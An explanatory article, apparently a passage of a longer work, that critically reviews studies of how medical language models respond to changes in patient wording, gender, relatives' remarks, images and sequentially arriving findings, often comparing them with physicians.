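Before counting a changed answer as an error, a tester needs to know whether a good doctor would have changed it too. The tester can give the two versions to separate groups of doctors, as with the exam questions whose right answer was removed, because a doctor who read both might notice the edit and try to be consistent.

But different doctors often disagree about identical text. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to place psychiatric cases on a four-level scale of urgency, and two clinicians who read the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. The test therefore needs another group of doctors to read the unedited text, just as it needs a second run of the model, and only the changes beyond that baseline count as an effect of the edit:

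| Invented results, % of answers changed | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading of the same text | 5 | 18 |
| After the edit | 20 | 22 |
| Effect of the edit | 15 | 4 |

The doctors in this example change slightly more answers than the model does, but most of their changes come from ordinary disagreement. The edit raises the share of changed answers by 4 percentage points for the doctors and 15 for the model. The 11-point gap is a rough estimate of how much more the edit affects the model than it affects doctors.

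Agreement with doctors doesn't prove that an answer is right. If doctors take women's pain less seriously than men's, a model that has learned to do the same will pass a test that compares its answers with theirs. Researchers can't check the answers against patient outcomes either, because the patient described in an edited case doesn't exist.

### A comparison with ten physicians

Researchers at MIT have run a large part of this comparison. *The Medium is the Message* (2025) examined how non-clinical information in a patient's text affects the treatment advice of LLMs. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) built on that work and added physicians.

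The 1,954 cases include posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, messages from fictional cancer patients, short clinical scenarios and exam-style questions. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways, which produced 6,232 scenarios, counting the originals:

| Rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gender swapped | Turns a man into a woman, or the reverse |
| Gender removed | Refers to the patient as "they" |
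| Colourful tone | Adds words such as "really" and "very" to the symptoms |
| Uncertain tone | Adds words such as "maybe" and "I think" |

Only the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages have tone rewrites, because in those the patient is the writer. In one post, a 28-year-old woman says her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes and asks whether to worry. In the colourful version, her arms "really" sometimes hurt, and in the uncertain version, she isn't sure whether to worry.

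Before swapping patients' genders, the researchers removed cases containing words such as "pregnant", "ovary" or "prostate". This removes the most obvious cases in which sex matters, but misses those in which a doctor would consider pregnancy even though the text never mentions it, such as unexplained abdominal pain in a young woman. Some of the changes in answers after a swap may therefore have been appropriate.

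Each reader answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in, and whether they need a test, a referral or another medical resource. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 sets of answers. Three of them read each scenario in the physicians' share of the set, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority answer on the original version of each case became the answer key.

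The five models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, all well behind the best models of 2026. Each model answered three times and its majority answer counted, which reduces chance variation between runs.

GPT-4o matched the answer key on 91.7% of the original cases, and individual physicians matched it on 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 points when the cases were reworded in colourful language, and the physicians' accuracy also fell, as the next table shows. The table's figures come from the published averages for each source, and every column compares the rewritten cases with originals from the same sources.

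| Fall in accuracy (points) | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 5.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | −0.9 (a gain) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.2 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 13.2 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 14.8 |

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that LLMs are more sensitive than physicians to gender and tone. That is clearly true of Qwen and DeepSeek, and of GPT-4o when the tone changes. Llama lost about as much as the physicians did when the wording was colourful. MedGemma was the steadiest but the least accurate on the original cases, at 74.2%. A program that always gave the more common answer to each question would have scored about 84% or 85%, so MedGemma's stability is of little use.

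The physicians' losses are probably overstated. On the original cases, the answer key was the majority vote of the same three doctors being scored, so each doctor's own vote counted towards it. Other doctors read the rewritten cases, and they would probably have scored a little lower even on the original text, because doctors disagree. The study had no second group reading the originals, so its results don't separate this difference from the effect of the rewrites. The true gap between GPT-4o and the physicians may be wider than the table suggests.

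#### Cases on which the physicians held steady

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical content, so a changed answer might be correct. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each question using only the cases in which the rewrite did not change the physicians' majority answer. Averaged over all four rewrites, the loss on these cases was 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek. The physicians gained 0.8 points.

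GPT-4o's average hides a difference between the rewrites. It lost about 5.4 points after either change of tone but only 1 to 2 after a change of gender. DeepSeek's losses were almost all on visits and on tests or referrals, with less than one point on home care. (The summary of results gives its loss on visits as 12.5 points, but the detailed figures average 22.5.)

This way of selecting cases favours the physicians. The answer key is the physicians' majority answer to the original version, so keeping only the cases with an unchanged majority keeps only those in which the second group's majority was also "correct". If the researchers had instead kept only the cases on which GPT-4o's answer didn't change, its score would not have fallen. The physicians' gain of 0.8 points therefore doesn't show that wording has no effect on doctors. Their losses of 2 to 5 points on all cases are the fairer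 comparison.

The discarded cases were those in which the physicians' majority changed, about 9% to 27% depending on the question and the rewrite. On home care, it changed in 59 of 223 cases after the colourful rewrite. Some of these changes must reflect ordinary disagreement, but nobody can tell how many without a second reading of the originals.

The selected cases are much better evidence about the models. Two separate groups of doctors agreed on each one, so a model that changed a correct answer probably made a mistake. In one case, a cancer patient has had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week and asks whether the treatment is the cause. The uncertain version only adds "some" before "difficulty" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. The doctors wanted to see the patient and order tests in both versions. Four of the five models, including GPT-4o, no longer recommended either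 in the uncertain version.

Hesitant wording can also lead models to recommend unnecessary tests. Another patient has stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for tests in either version. All five models recommended no tests for the original version, but all five recommended them when the patient sounded less sure. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. If hesitant wording leads a model to recommend less care in one case and more in another, a doctor would find it hard to correct for the effect.

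The gender swap also allows a check for bias. MedGemma's advice on visits was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men, which Gourabathina and colleagues describe as a disadvantage for women. After the swap presented the women as men and the men as women, the advice was still 5.5 points less accurate for the patients who were originally women. The gap should have reversed if the model had simply treated women worse, so the women in this set may just have had harder cases.

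### A relative's opinion and ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health is OpenAI's health advice service for the public. It launched in January 2026, and within weeks OpenAI reported that about 40 million people used it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested its triage, or advice on how urgently a patient needs care.

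The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added test results and examination findings. That made 60 vignettes. Each ran in 16 conditions, which combined four details:

- whether the patient was Black or white
- whether the patient was a man or a woman
- whether family or friends had played down the symptoms
- whether something made care hard to reach, such as a lack of insurance or transport

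In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set one correct level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

In these borderline cases, the remark from family or friends changed the advice, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Without the remark, the advice differed from the tool's baseline advice for the same vignette in 8 of 240 responses. With it, the advice differed in 32 of 240:

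odds without the remark: 8 / 232 ≈ 0.034

odds with the remark: 32 / 208 ≈ 0.154

odds ratio: 0.154 / 0.034 ≈ 4.5

The advice changed four times as often (13.3% versus 3.3%), which gives a simple odds ratio of 4.5. The published odds ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each case, and the cases differ greatly in how easily the advice changes.

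An odds ratio of 11.7 can describe a strong effect on a few cases, and it doesn't mean that advice changed nearly 12 times as often. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that eight of ten borderline cases never change and the other two are finely balanced. In those two, the advice changes in 1 of 6 responses without the remark and in 7 of 10 with it. The odds of a change rise from 1/5 to 7/3, a ratio of about 11.7. Across all ten cases, the share of changed advice rises only from 3.3% to 14%, an odds ratio of 4.7.

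The odds ratio counts any change in the advice, whether towards more or less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their reply to the reviewers that 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Eight of the 40 happened without any remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 changes with the remark made the advice less urgent. The remark seems to have made the advice less stable, but it is much less clear that it made the advice systematically less urgent.

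Most of these changes were not errors by the study's standard either, because physicians had accepted both levels. Only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline cases recommended less urgent care than the physicians thought safe. In the urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, the advice was not urgent enough in 15 of 112 responses with the remark and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No doctors read the cases with and without the remark, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT Health gave a relative's opinion more weight than a doctor would.

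#### Race, gender and test results

Race and gender had no significant effect. In the same urgent and emergency cases, the advice was too relaxed in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The odds ratio within cases was 1.96 (confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), so the true odds of overly relaxed advice could be anywhere from about half to about 7.5 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. A very large and consistent bias would probably have shown up, but a smaller one might not have.

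Test results and examination findings made far more difference than anything about the patient's identity. In the cases with a single correct level of care, they raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Much of the gain came from people who could safely stay at home. The tool told 95% of these people to seek more care than they needed when it lacked the findings, and 34% when it had them. A doctor might also be more cautious without an examination, so it seems right that the advice changed.

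Normal test results had a less defensible effect in one scenario about suicidal thoughts. A banner with crisis line details appeared in all 16 conditions without test results and in none of the 16 with them, although normal results are little help in judging suicide risk. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often with test results. OpenAI's platform displays the banner below the model's reply, so a separate safety system may be at fault.

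### Missed emergencies and the answer format

The study's most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). It told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department, sometimes after identifying the danger in its explanation.

Those 64 responses cover only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The tool underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. After a reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones, including stroke and meningitis, and the tool got all 128 responses right. The 52% is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, but it did consistently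 underestimate the asthma attack.

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera replied that the test's format had caused much of the failure. The prompt required the tool to choose one letter from A to D using only the information in the message, and the tool could not ask questions. Few patients use a chatbot that way. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of their reply, contains two experiments with rather different results.

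The first is the one from March. It used 17 new scenarios and five models: GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models. With exam-style prompts the models were right 63.6% of the time, and with ordinary patient messages and free-text replies 70.1%. The researchers then ran an asthma case 25 times in each format, changing only the kind of answer they asked for:

| Correct emergency advice, out of 25 | One letter | Free text |
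|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Three of the five models gave the right advice in free text but the wrong advice when they had to answer with a letter. This is strong evidence that requiring a letter can cause errors. But the evidence comes from one case, which the researchers wrote with the help of LLMs, and free text raised overall accuracy by much less.

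In the second experiment, which used the 60 original vignettes and six models, free-text answers were no longer more accurate. With the original prompt, 81.8% of answers were acceptable. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as ordinary messages, 78.7% of answers were acceptable if the models replied freely and 84.4%, the best result, if they had to answer with a letter. Asking for a letter therefore did not lower accuracy in general.

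For the emergencies behind the 52% figure, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original prompt and 50% of free-text answers. All of the free-text failures advised same-day care. The scale has no level for that between "within 24 to 48 hours" and the emergency department now, and the two LLMs that graded the replies chose the lower level. Many free-text replies also depended on something the patient first had to check or report. A same-day appointment may or may not be enough for a person with worsening asthma, but it is much safer than waiting two days.

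The 17% isn't directly comparable with the 52%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only the plain version of each vignette, in which the patient was a white man, relatives made no remark and there was no barrier to care. ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of just one of the four emergency vignettes in that version. The team also couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

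Other evidence also suggests that forcing a chatbot to answer with a letter doesn't by itself lead to many missed emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues made 15 chatbots rate the urgency of psychiatric cases on a similar four-level scale. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. The messages describing the cases contained every fact needed for the decision. About three quarters were in the patient's own voice, and the rest were from someone else, such as a relative. The low rate of missed emergencies may not apply to asthma, where the danger depends on how the attack is developing.

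#### What the reply leaves standing

The reply gives good reasons to doubt that 52% is a general failure rate. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's advice on asthma was safe, and it offers no other explanation for the effect of relatives' opinions, because the second experiment didn't include those opinions.

One of its smaller tests strengthens that finding. The researchers ran the symptoms-only versions of the original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts on two models under all 16 conditions, half of which included the remark from family or friends.

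| Sent to the emergency department, out of 8 | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asthma | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, ketoacidosis | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asthma | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ketoacidosis | 8 | 1 |

The remark didn't change GPT-5.2's advice, but Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave less urgent advice on ketoacidosis when the remark was included. A difference of 8 against 1 is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. Requiring Claude to answer with a letter may have contributed, but it can't explain the difference because the format was the same with and without the remark.

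This result can also be interpreted without a comparison with doctors. Ketoacidosis is an emergency whatever the family thinks, and the three physicians had accepted only one answer. In a borderline case, a relative's opinion might reasonably decide between two acceptable answers.

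## Relevant details that fail to change the answer

Claude Opus 4.6 gave less urgent advice about ketoacidosis because it gave more weight to a relative's remark than to the decisive symptoms in its prompt. A model can also miss a decisive fact without a misleading remark, because the rest of the case looks familiar. For example, a patient's story may resemble hundreds of textbook cases of one disease, and the model diagnoses that disease even though a single finding rules it out.

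Tests of invariance can't detect this fault, since a model that ignored the case entirely would pass all of them.

A model that neglects only some of its cases also gains from this. Suppose an irrelevant sentence changes 10% of a model's answers when the model takes the details of the case into account. A second model has the same weakness but answers 60% of questions from a familiar pattern, whatever the details. The sentence can affect only the other 40% of its answers:

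0.40 × 10% = 4%

With these invented numbers, the second model looks more than twice as robust because it uses less of the case.

This makes the good results of stronger models harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues found that a stray remark rarely changed an answer that Llama or Qwen already favoured by a wide margin. The same margin might also stop a biopsy result from changing the answer. To check for this, a tester has to change a detail that should change the answer.

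### Familiar cases with one odd fact

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions that look like ordinary exam questions but contain a detail that makes the usual answer wrong. The test is built around the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for fixating on a familiar solution when the problem needs a different one.

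One of them involves a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, and who has no brain. Anticoagulants and brain bleeds appear together in a great many medical texts, but a patient without a brain can't have a bleed in it. GPT-4o still thought a bleed was possible because the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, was abnormal. Nobody would expect a normal EEG from this patient. The right choice was to ask for more history, since the patient's lethargy might be nothing new. (A careful doctor could object that the membranes inside the skull can bleed too, so the item is less watertight than it looks.)

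Other questions put a measurement just past the usual cutoff for treatment and add a fact that means the cutoff does not apply. In real medicine, for example, an oxygen saturation of 90% is low for most people but on target for some patients with chronic lung disease.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models, all from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each), and OpenAI's o1 (48%). o1 also leads Vals AI's MedQA list, with 96.52%. Several other models did no better than guessing.

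The doctors' 66% is also low, given that a panel of three physicians had judged the questions reasonable for a new medical graduate. On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five doctors were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, which implies about 52% on the other 80, where the doctors averaged 73%. The questions most doctors missed were therefore about as hard for the model as the rest, and it reliably answered nine of those 20 correctly. As in the Spanish exams, different questions seem to be hard for people and for models.

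#### Confidence in wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also examined whether the models were less confident when they were wrong. They asked each question 15 times, changing only the patient's age, by up to ten days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. They then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model gives the same answer in 12 of 15 runs, its confidence is 0.8. The squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if that answer is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. Even the best models were overconfident by this measure, and the smaller ones were worse.

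The method may exaggerate the problem. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which makes a model pick its top choice almost every time. A model that only slightly preferred an answer would then repeat it in nearly every run and look certain. The result still matters to a doctor who checks an answer by asking again, because these models often repeated their mistakes.

It is less clear that fixation caused the mistakes. In a question about a blood pressure reading and an amputated limb, o1 proposed repeating the measurement on the patient's forehead with special cuffs that do not exist. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the habit of rechecking a doubtful reading, but o1 also made up a fact. They acknowledge that their expert reviewers checked the medical content but not whether the questions measure the Einstellung effect, and that doctors are unlikely to see such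 cases in practice.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the test in a comparison of 61 models, among them newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mean score was 36.8%, against 78.4% on MedQA. These averages include small open models, so they are a poor guide to how the best models perform. Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points when the researchers shuffled the answer options and by 2 points when they kept the order fixed, so some of its answers evidently depended on an option's position in the list.

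### Swapping the decisive finding

A trick question by itself can't show whether the model would have diagnosed an ordinary version of the patient correctly, so a tester needs both versions. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 such pairs, made from a public collection of simulated patients covering 49 diseases. To make the altered version of each patient, an LLM replaced the findings that distinguish the patient's disease from its closest rival with findings typical of the rival. This made the rival the correct diagnosis and left the rest of the case unchanged.

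The next table covers only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the original patient correctly. These made up 54% of pairs for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top and bottom rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Diagnosis of the altered patient (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new, correct one | 29.1 | 20.5 | 29.4 |
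| The original one | 51.9 | 60.9 | 43.0 |
| Something else | 19.1 | 18.6 | 27.7 |

All three models kept the old diagnosis much more often than they found the new one.

Chen and colleagues made the cases hard on purpose, keeping only patients for whom the source data gave the correct disease and its rival almost the same probability. Guessing between the two diseases doesn't explain GPT-5's errors, though. A model that guessed at random between them would keep the old diagnosis in half of the altered cases, about as often as GPT-5 did, but it would find the new one in the other half. GPT-5 found it in only 29%. The unchanged part of the patient's story probably led it to repeat the first diagnosis.

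Another explanation is that the altered cases were still ambiguous. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them, which is evidence against this explanation. However, they were checking whether the intended diagnoses were appropriate, which is easier than diagnosing from scratch.

The design of Chen and colleagues' test suggests that the models had knowledge they didn't use. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 judged each pair, which entered the test only if at least two agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini had therefore endorsed the new diagnosis in every pair, yet both usually missed it when they had to name the disease themselves. They may have been too lenient as judges, or a model may use a decisive finding more readily when asked about the disease the finding points to.

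Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more prone to this fault because they have learned the usual patterns better. Their evidence is thin, because a weak model can rarely repeat its first diagnosis simply because its answers are erratic. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, kept the old diagnosis in only 36.7% of the pairs in which it had diagnosed the first patient correctly, but it diagnosed both patients correctly in just 3.2% of all pairs. GPT-5 diagnosed both correctly in 15.8%, more than any other model without added tools.

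#### Swapping the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, the Microsoft team that removed images from exam questions (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also replaced them. They chose 40 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine whose answers depended on a specific visual feature, and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option. The text and options stayed the same, but that option became the correct answer.

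GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The o4-mini model lost 34.2 points, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed. GPT-5's drop is about 13 of the 40 questions, too many to attribute to chance. But 51.7% is far above the 20% expected from guessing, so GPT-5 must often have followed the new image.

Gu and colleagues see the fall as a sign that the models rely on learned links between images and answers, but they note that the new images may be harder to read or more ambiguous. Another possibility is that the models relied on the text, which still described the first patient. GPT-5 did this in the study of chest X-rays, where its accuracy collapsed once the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Trusting the text there is a mistake by the test's standard, though a radiologist might suspect that someone had attached the wrong scan.

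The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but the wrong answers could. If the models mostly repeated the original diagnosis, they probably didn't use the new image. If their errors were spread over all the other options, the image was probably just difficult. Doctors' scores on both sets of images would also help.

### Asking a model to write the change

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had the models alter the cases themselves. Each of six models first answered 150 MedQA questions. For each question, the researchers then picked a different option and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the patient that would make this option correct. The model rewrote the case and answered it again. An attempt was valid if the new answer was the chosen option and the change was small and plausible. One such attempt changed the patient's weight in the heparin question.

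Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. The last column below comes from a separate test in which the researchers added a sentence about the patient's race and sex.

| Model | MedQA accuracy (%) | Valid changes (%) | Answers changed by race and sex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1 | 63.3 | 16.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 81.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
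| GPT-4o mini | 79.4 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9 | 10.7 | 48.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0 | 18.0 | 59.3 |

MiniMax and DeepSeek were about equally accurate and about equally stable, yet MiniMax wrote valid changes two and a half times as often.

Writing a valid change is a different skill from using a fact. A doctor who never overlooks a patient's weight might still struggle to invent a small change that makes a particular wrong option right, and for some options no such change may exist. In 385 of the 672 failed attempts, the model proposed a change but its answer stayed the same. The model may have failed to use a decisive change, or it may have rightly kept its answer because the change was a poor one.

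One of these failures is clearly of the second kind. The case described a 24-year-old man with an inflamed bowel, and the question asked which biopsy finding is most specific for his disease. GPT-4o mini tried to make a different finding correct by changing the patient's sex to female. It then sensibly repeated its original answer, and the attempt counted as invalid.

LLMs also did all the judging. GPT-4o mini rated the plausibility of 837 of the 900 changes, and MedGemma rated the rest. No clinician checked whether a "valid" change made the new answer correct. The study therefore shows that these models are bad at a task related to sensitivity, but it doesn't measure how often they overlook a decisive fact.

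#### Adding race and sex to the case

In the separate invariance test, the researchers put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question, using six combinations of race and sex, and compared the answers with those for the unmodified question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

This figure is a poor estimate of demographic bias. The program used the patient's age if the question opened with one in the expected form, and otherwise wrote 45. In one case, the added sentence introduced a 45-year-old white man, but the original text described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma changed its answer with four of the six added sentences, but it is unclear what a good answer to such a muddled case would be. Chance also accounts for part of the figure.

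The published numbers also look inconsistent. Each model made 900 comparisons, so the average of the rates in the table's last column should equal the overall rate of 20.3%, but it is 36%. The two figures may measure different things, but one is probably wrong or mislabelled.

### How far a finding should move a diagnosis

Most findings only make a diagnosis somewhat more or less likely, and a doctor can go wrong by giving them too much weight or too little. Medical teachers test this judgment with script concordance testing. As *ER-Reason* (2025) explains, the test-taker gets a clinical scenario, a hypothesis and a new piece of evidence, and has to say how belief in the hypothesis should change.

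Take a man who is short of breath after a long flight. The hypothesis is a pulmonary embolism, and the new finding is that one of his calves is swollen. The usual scale runs from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same item, and the usual scoring method gives credit according to how many of them agree:

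credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose six of ten doctors choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. A model that answers +1 gets full credit. An answer of +2, which treats the calf finding as proof, gets 3/6 = 0.5. An answer of 0, which ignores the finding, gets 1/6 ≈ 0.17, and a negative answer gets no credit.

This scoring affects how to read the results. If the ten doctors on the panel took their own test, their average credit on this item would be:

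(6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10 ≈ 0.77

A score of 77% would therefore match a typical expert's, so evaluations should compare models with doctors on the same items rather than with a perfect score.

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues turned the method into a public test for LLMs, described in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. The test has 750 questions from ten sets covering several specialties. The models, which included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, often scored lower than senior residents (doctors near the end of their specialist training), according to AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*. *ER-Reason* likewise reports that the models consistently performed worse than expert clinicians.

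In ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy concludes that advanced models often give too much weight to trivial details and also fail to update their conclusions when information about the patient changes. Making the models less responsive in general would therefore reduce the first mistake but worsen the second. The researchers blame overconfidence, and McCoy adds that some training meant to make models more helpful has increased it.

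The main objection to script concordance is that it rewards agreement with a panel, and the panel can be wrong. If most doctors give a swollen calf too much weight, a model that weighs it correctly will lose credit. *Medmarks*, by Warner and colleagues, includes the 750 questions, so GPT-5.2 and other newer models have also taken this test. The *Medmarks* ranking, which Gemini 3 Pro leads, combines it with many other tests, so the ranking can't show how well a particular model weighs new evidence.

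### Findings that arrive one at a time

In an exam, the decisive finding is already on the page when the model starts to answer. On a ward it may arrive on the third day. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested how models respond as findings come in. (This is a different team from the one that compared OpenEvidence with general models.)

The researchers define a finding's value as its ability to narrow down the possible diagnoses and to show whether there is enough evidence to commit to one. Suppose ten diagnoses are possible. A cough that fits all ten has no value, a scan that leaves three has a lot, and a biopsy that leaves only one is enough to make the diagnosis. The researchers call the point at which only the correct diagnosis remains the sufficiency boundary.

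The test has 1,050 cases from published case reports. Each case has about 26 findings and ten possible diagnoses. The model sees one finding at a time and must either wait for the next or give a final diagnosis. Answering before the boundary counts as premature, and waiting after it counts as delay. A model that never answers fails the case.

The smallest of the nine main models, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99.1% of cases. It was right 10.9% of the time, hardly better than a random choice from ten. Larger models waited longer, until the researchers let them reason step by step:

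| Without → with reasoning | Premature answers (%) | Accuracy when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 → 99.6 | 59.2 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 → 94.1 | 72.9 → 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 → 97.3 | 70.5 → 28.5 |

This reversal is surprising because reasoning made Qwen3-8B more resistant to irrelevant sentences in the tests by Hong and colleagues. One possible reason is that models learn to reason on problems that provide all the information upfront and require an answer at the end. A model that has already given its answer cannot use a decisive finding that arrives later.

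The boundary is stricter than medical practice in some situations. Doctors treat suspected meningitis before ruling out other causes, for example, because waiting is dangerous. But most of the early answers in this test were poor guesses. When the researchers made the models wait until the boundary to answer, accuracy on the affected cases rose by between 29.6 and 48.4 points, so the models could often use the decisive finding once they had it.

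Even then, the order of the findings affected the models' answers. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the findings that came before the boundary, 29.0% to 52.9% of the outcomes changed. Misleading findings added after the boundary also moved the models towards a diagnosis that the earlier evidence had already ruled out.

#### Waiting after the answer is clear

Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model tested separately, had the opposite problem. It answered prematurely in only 11.3% of cases, but in 59.8% it never answered, even after the decisive finding had appeared. It was correct in 34.2% of all cases and in about 85% of those it answered, so most of its failures were missing answers rather than wrong diagnoses.

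Claude was also one of three LLMs that had marked the sufficiency boundaries, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. Claude had therefore accepted the evidence as sufficient when annotating, but the decisive finding is much easier to recognise for an annotator who knows the diagnosis. Human reviewers checked only some of the boundaries, so a few may also be too early.

The program that Feng and colleagues built around the models also helps with this. It looks up which findings distinguish the diseases in question, has the model propose a diagnosis, and then asks it separately whether the patient's findings support that diagnosis over the others. The model must quote those findings, and the program checks that the quotations match the record. With the program, Claude's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 85.3%, and the share of unanswered cases fell to 8.4%. Rearranging the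 findings changed 2.9% of its diagnoses, down from 44.5%.

Much of the apparent failure to use evidence could therefore be corrected, at least in a test that listed ten diagnoses. The test also presented the findings in a preset order, so a model could not request a missing result, such as a biopsy, even when the diagnosis depended on it.

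## Finding evidence in a record and asking for what is missing

Feng, Lu and colleagues divided each case into separate findings for their models. Doctors on a ward have to pick out the findings themselves. A man with stomach pain might have blood test results that list his cholesterol alongside the pancreatic enzyme that explains the pain, with nothing to mark which one matters. Other facts won't be in his record until someone asks him a question or orders a scan.

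*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) separates two abilities that this work requires. Evidence application means using a medical rule correctly when given the question and the necessary facts. Evidence activation also requires the model to notice a problem in the patient's data that nobody has mentioned.

The heparin question tests application because it asks for a loading dose and gives the man's weight. To test activation, a doctor could paste in the man's pulse, oxygen level and blood results and ask only for an interpretation. The model would have to identify a possible clot before any dosing rule became relevant.

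One item in the new benchmark concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. Doctors often estimate this risk with the FIB-4 index, which combines the patient's age and platelet count with two liver enzymes, AST and ALT:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

For a 60-year-old with an AST of 80, an ALT of 64 and a platelet count of 150 (invented numbers, in the usual units), the index is (60 × 80) / (150 × 8) = 4.0. A value above 2.67 suggests advanced scarring. A laboratory report might flag the two raised enzymes but not print the index, so a model that only lists the abnormal results will miss the most important conclusion.

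### Scores on Med Evidence Bench

The benchmark is called Med Evidence Bench. It has 1,536 items at three levels, which clinicians from Chinese hospitals wrote and checked:

| Level | Items | What the model gets | Scores of the ten systems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975 to 0.997 |
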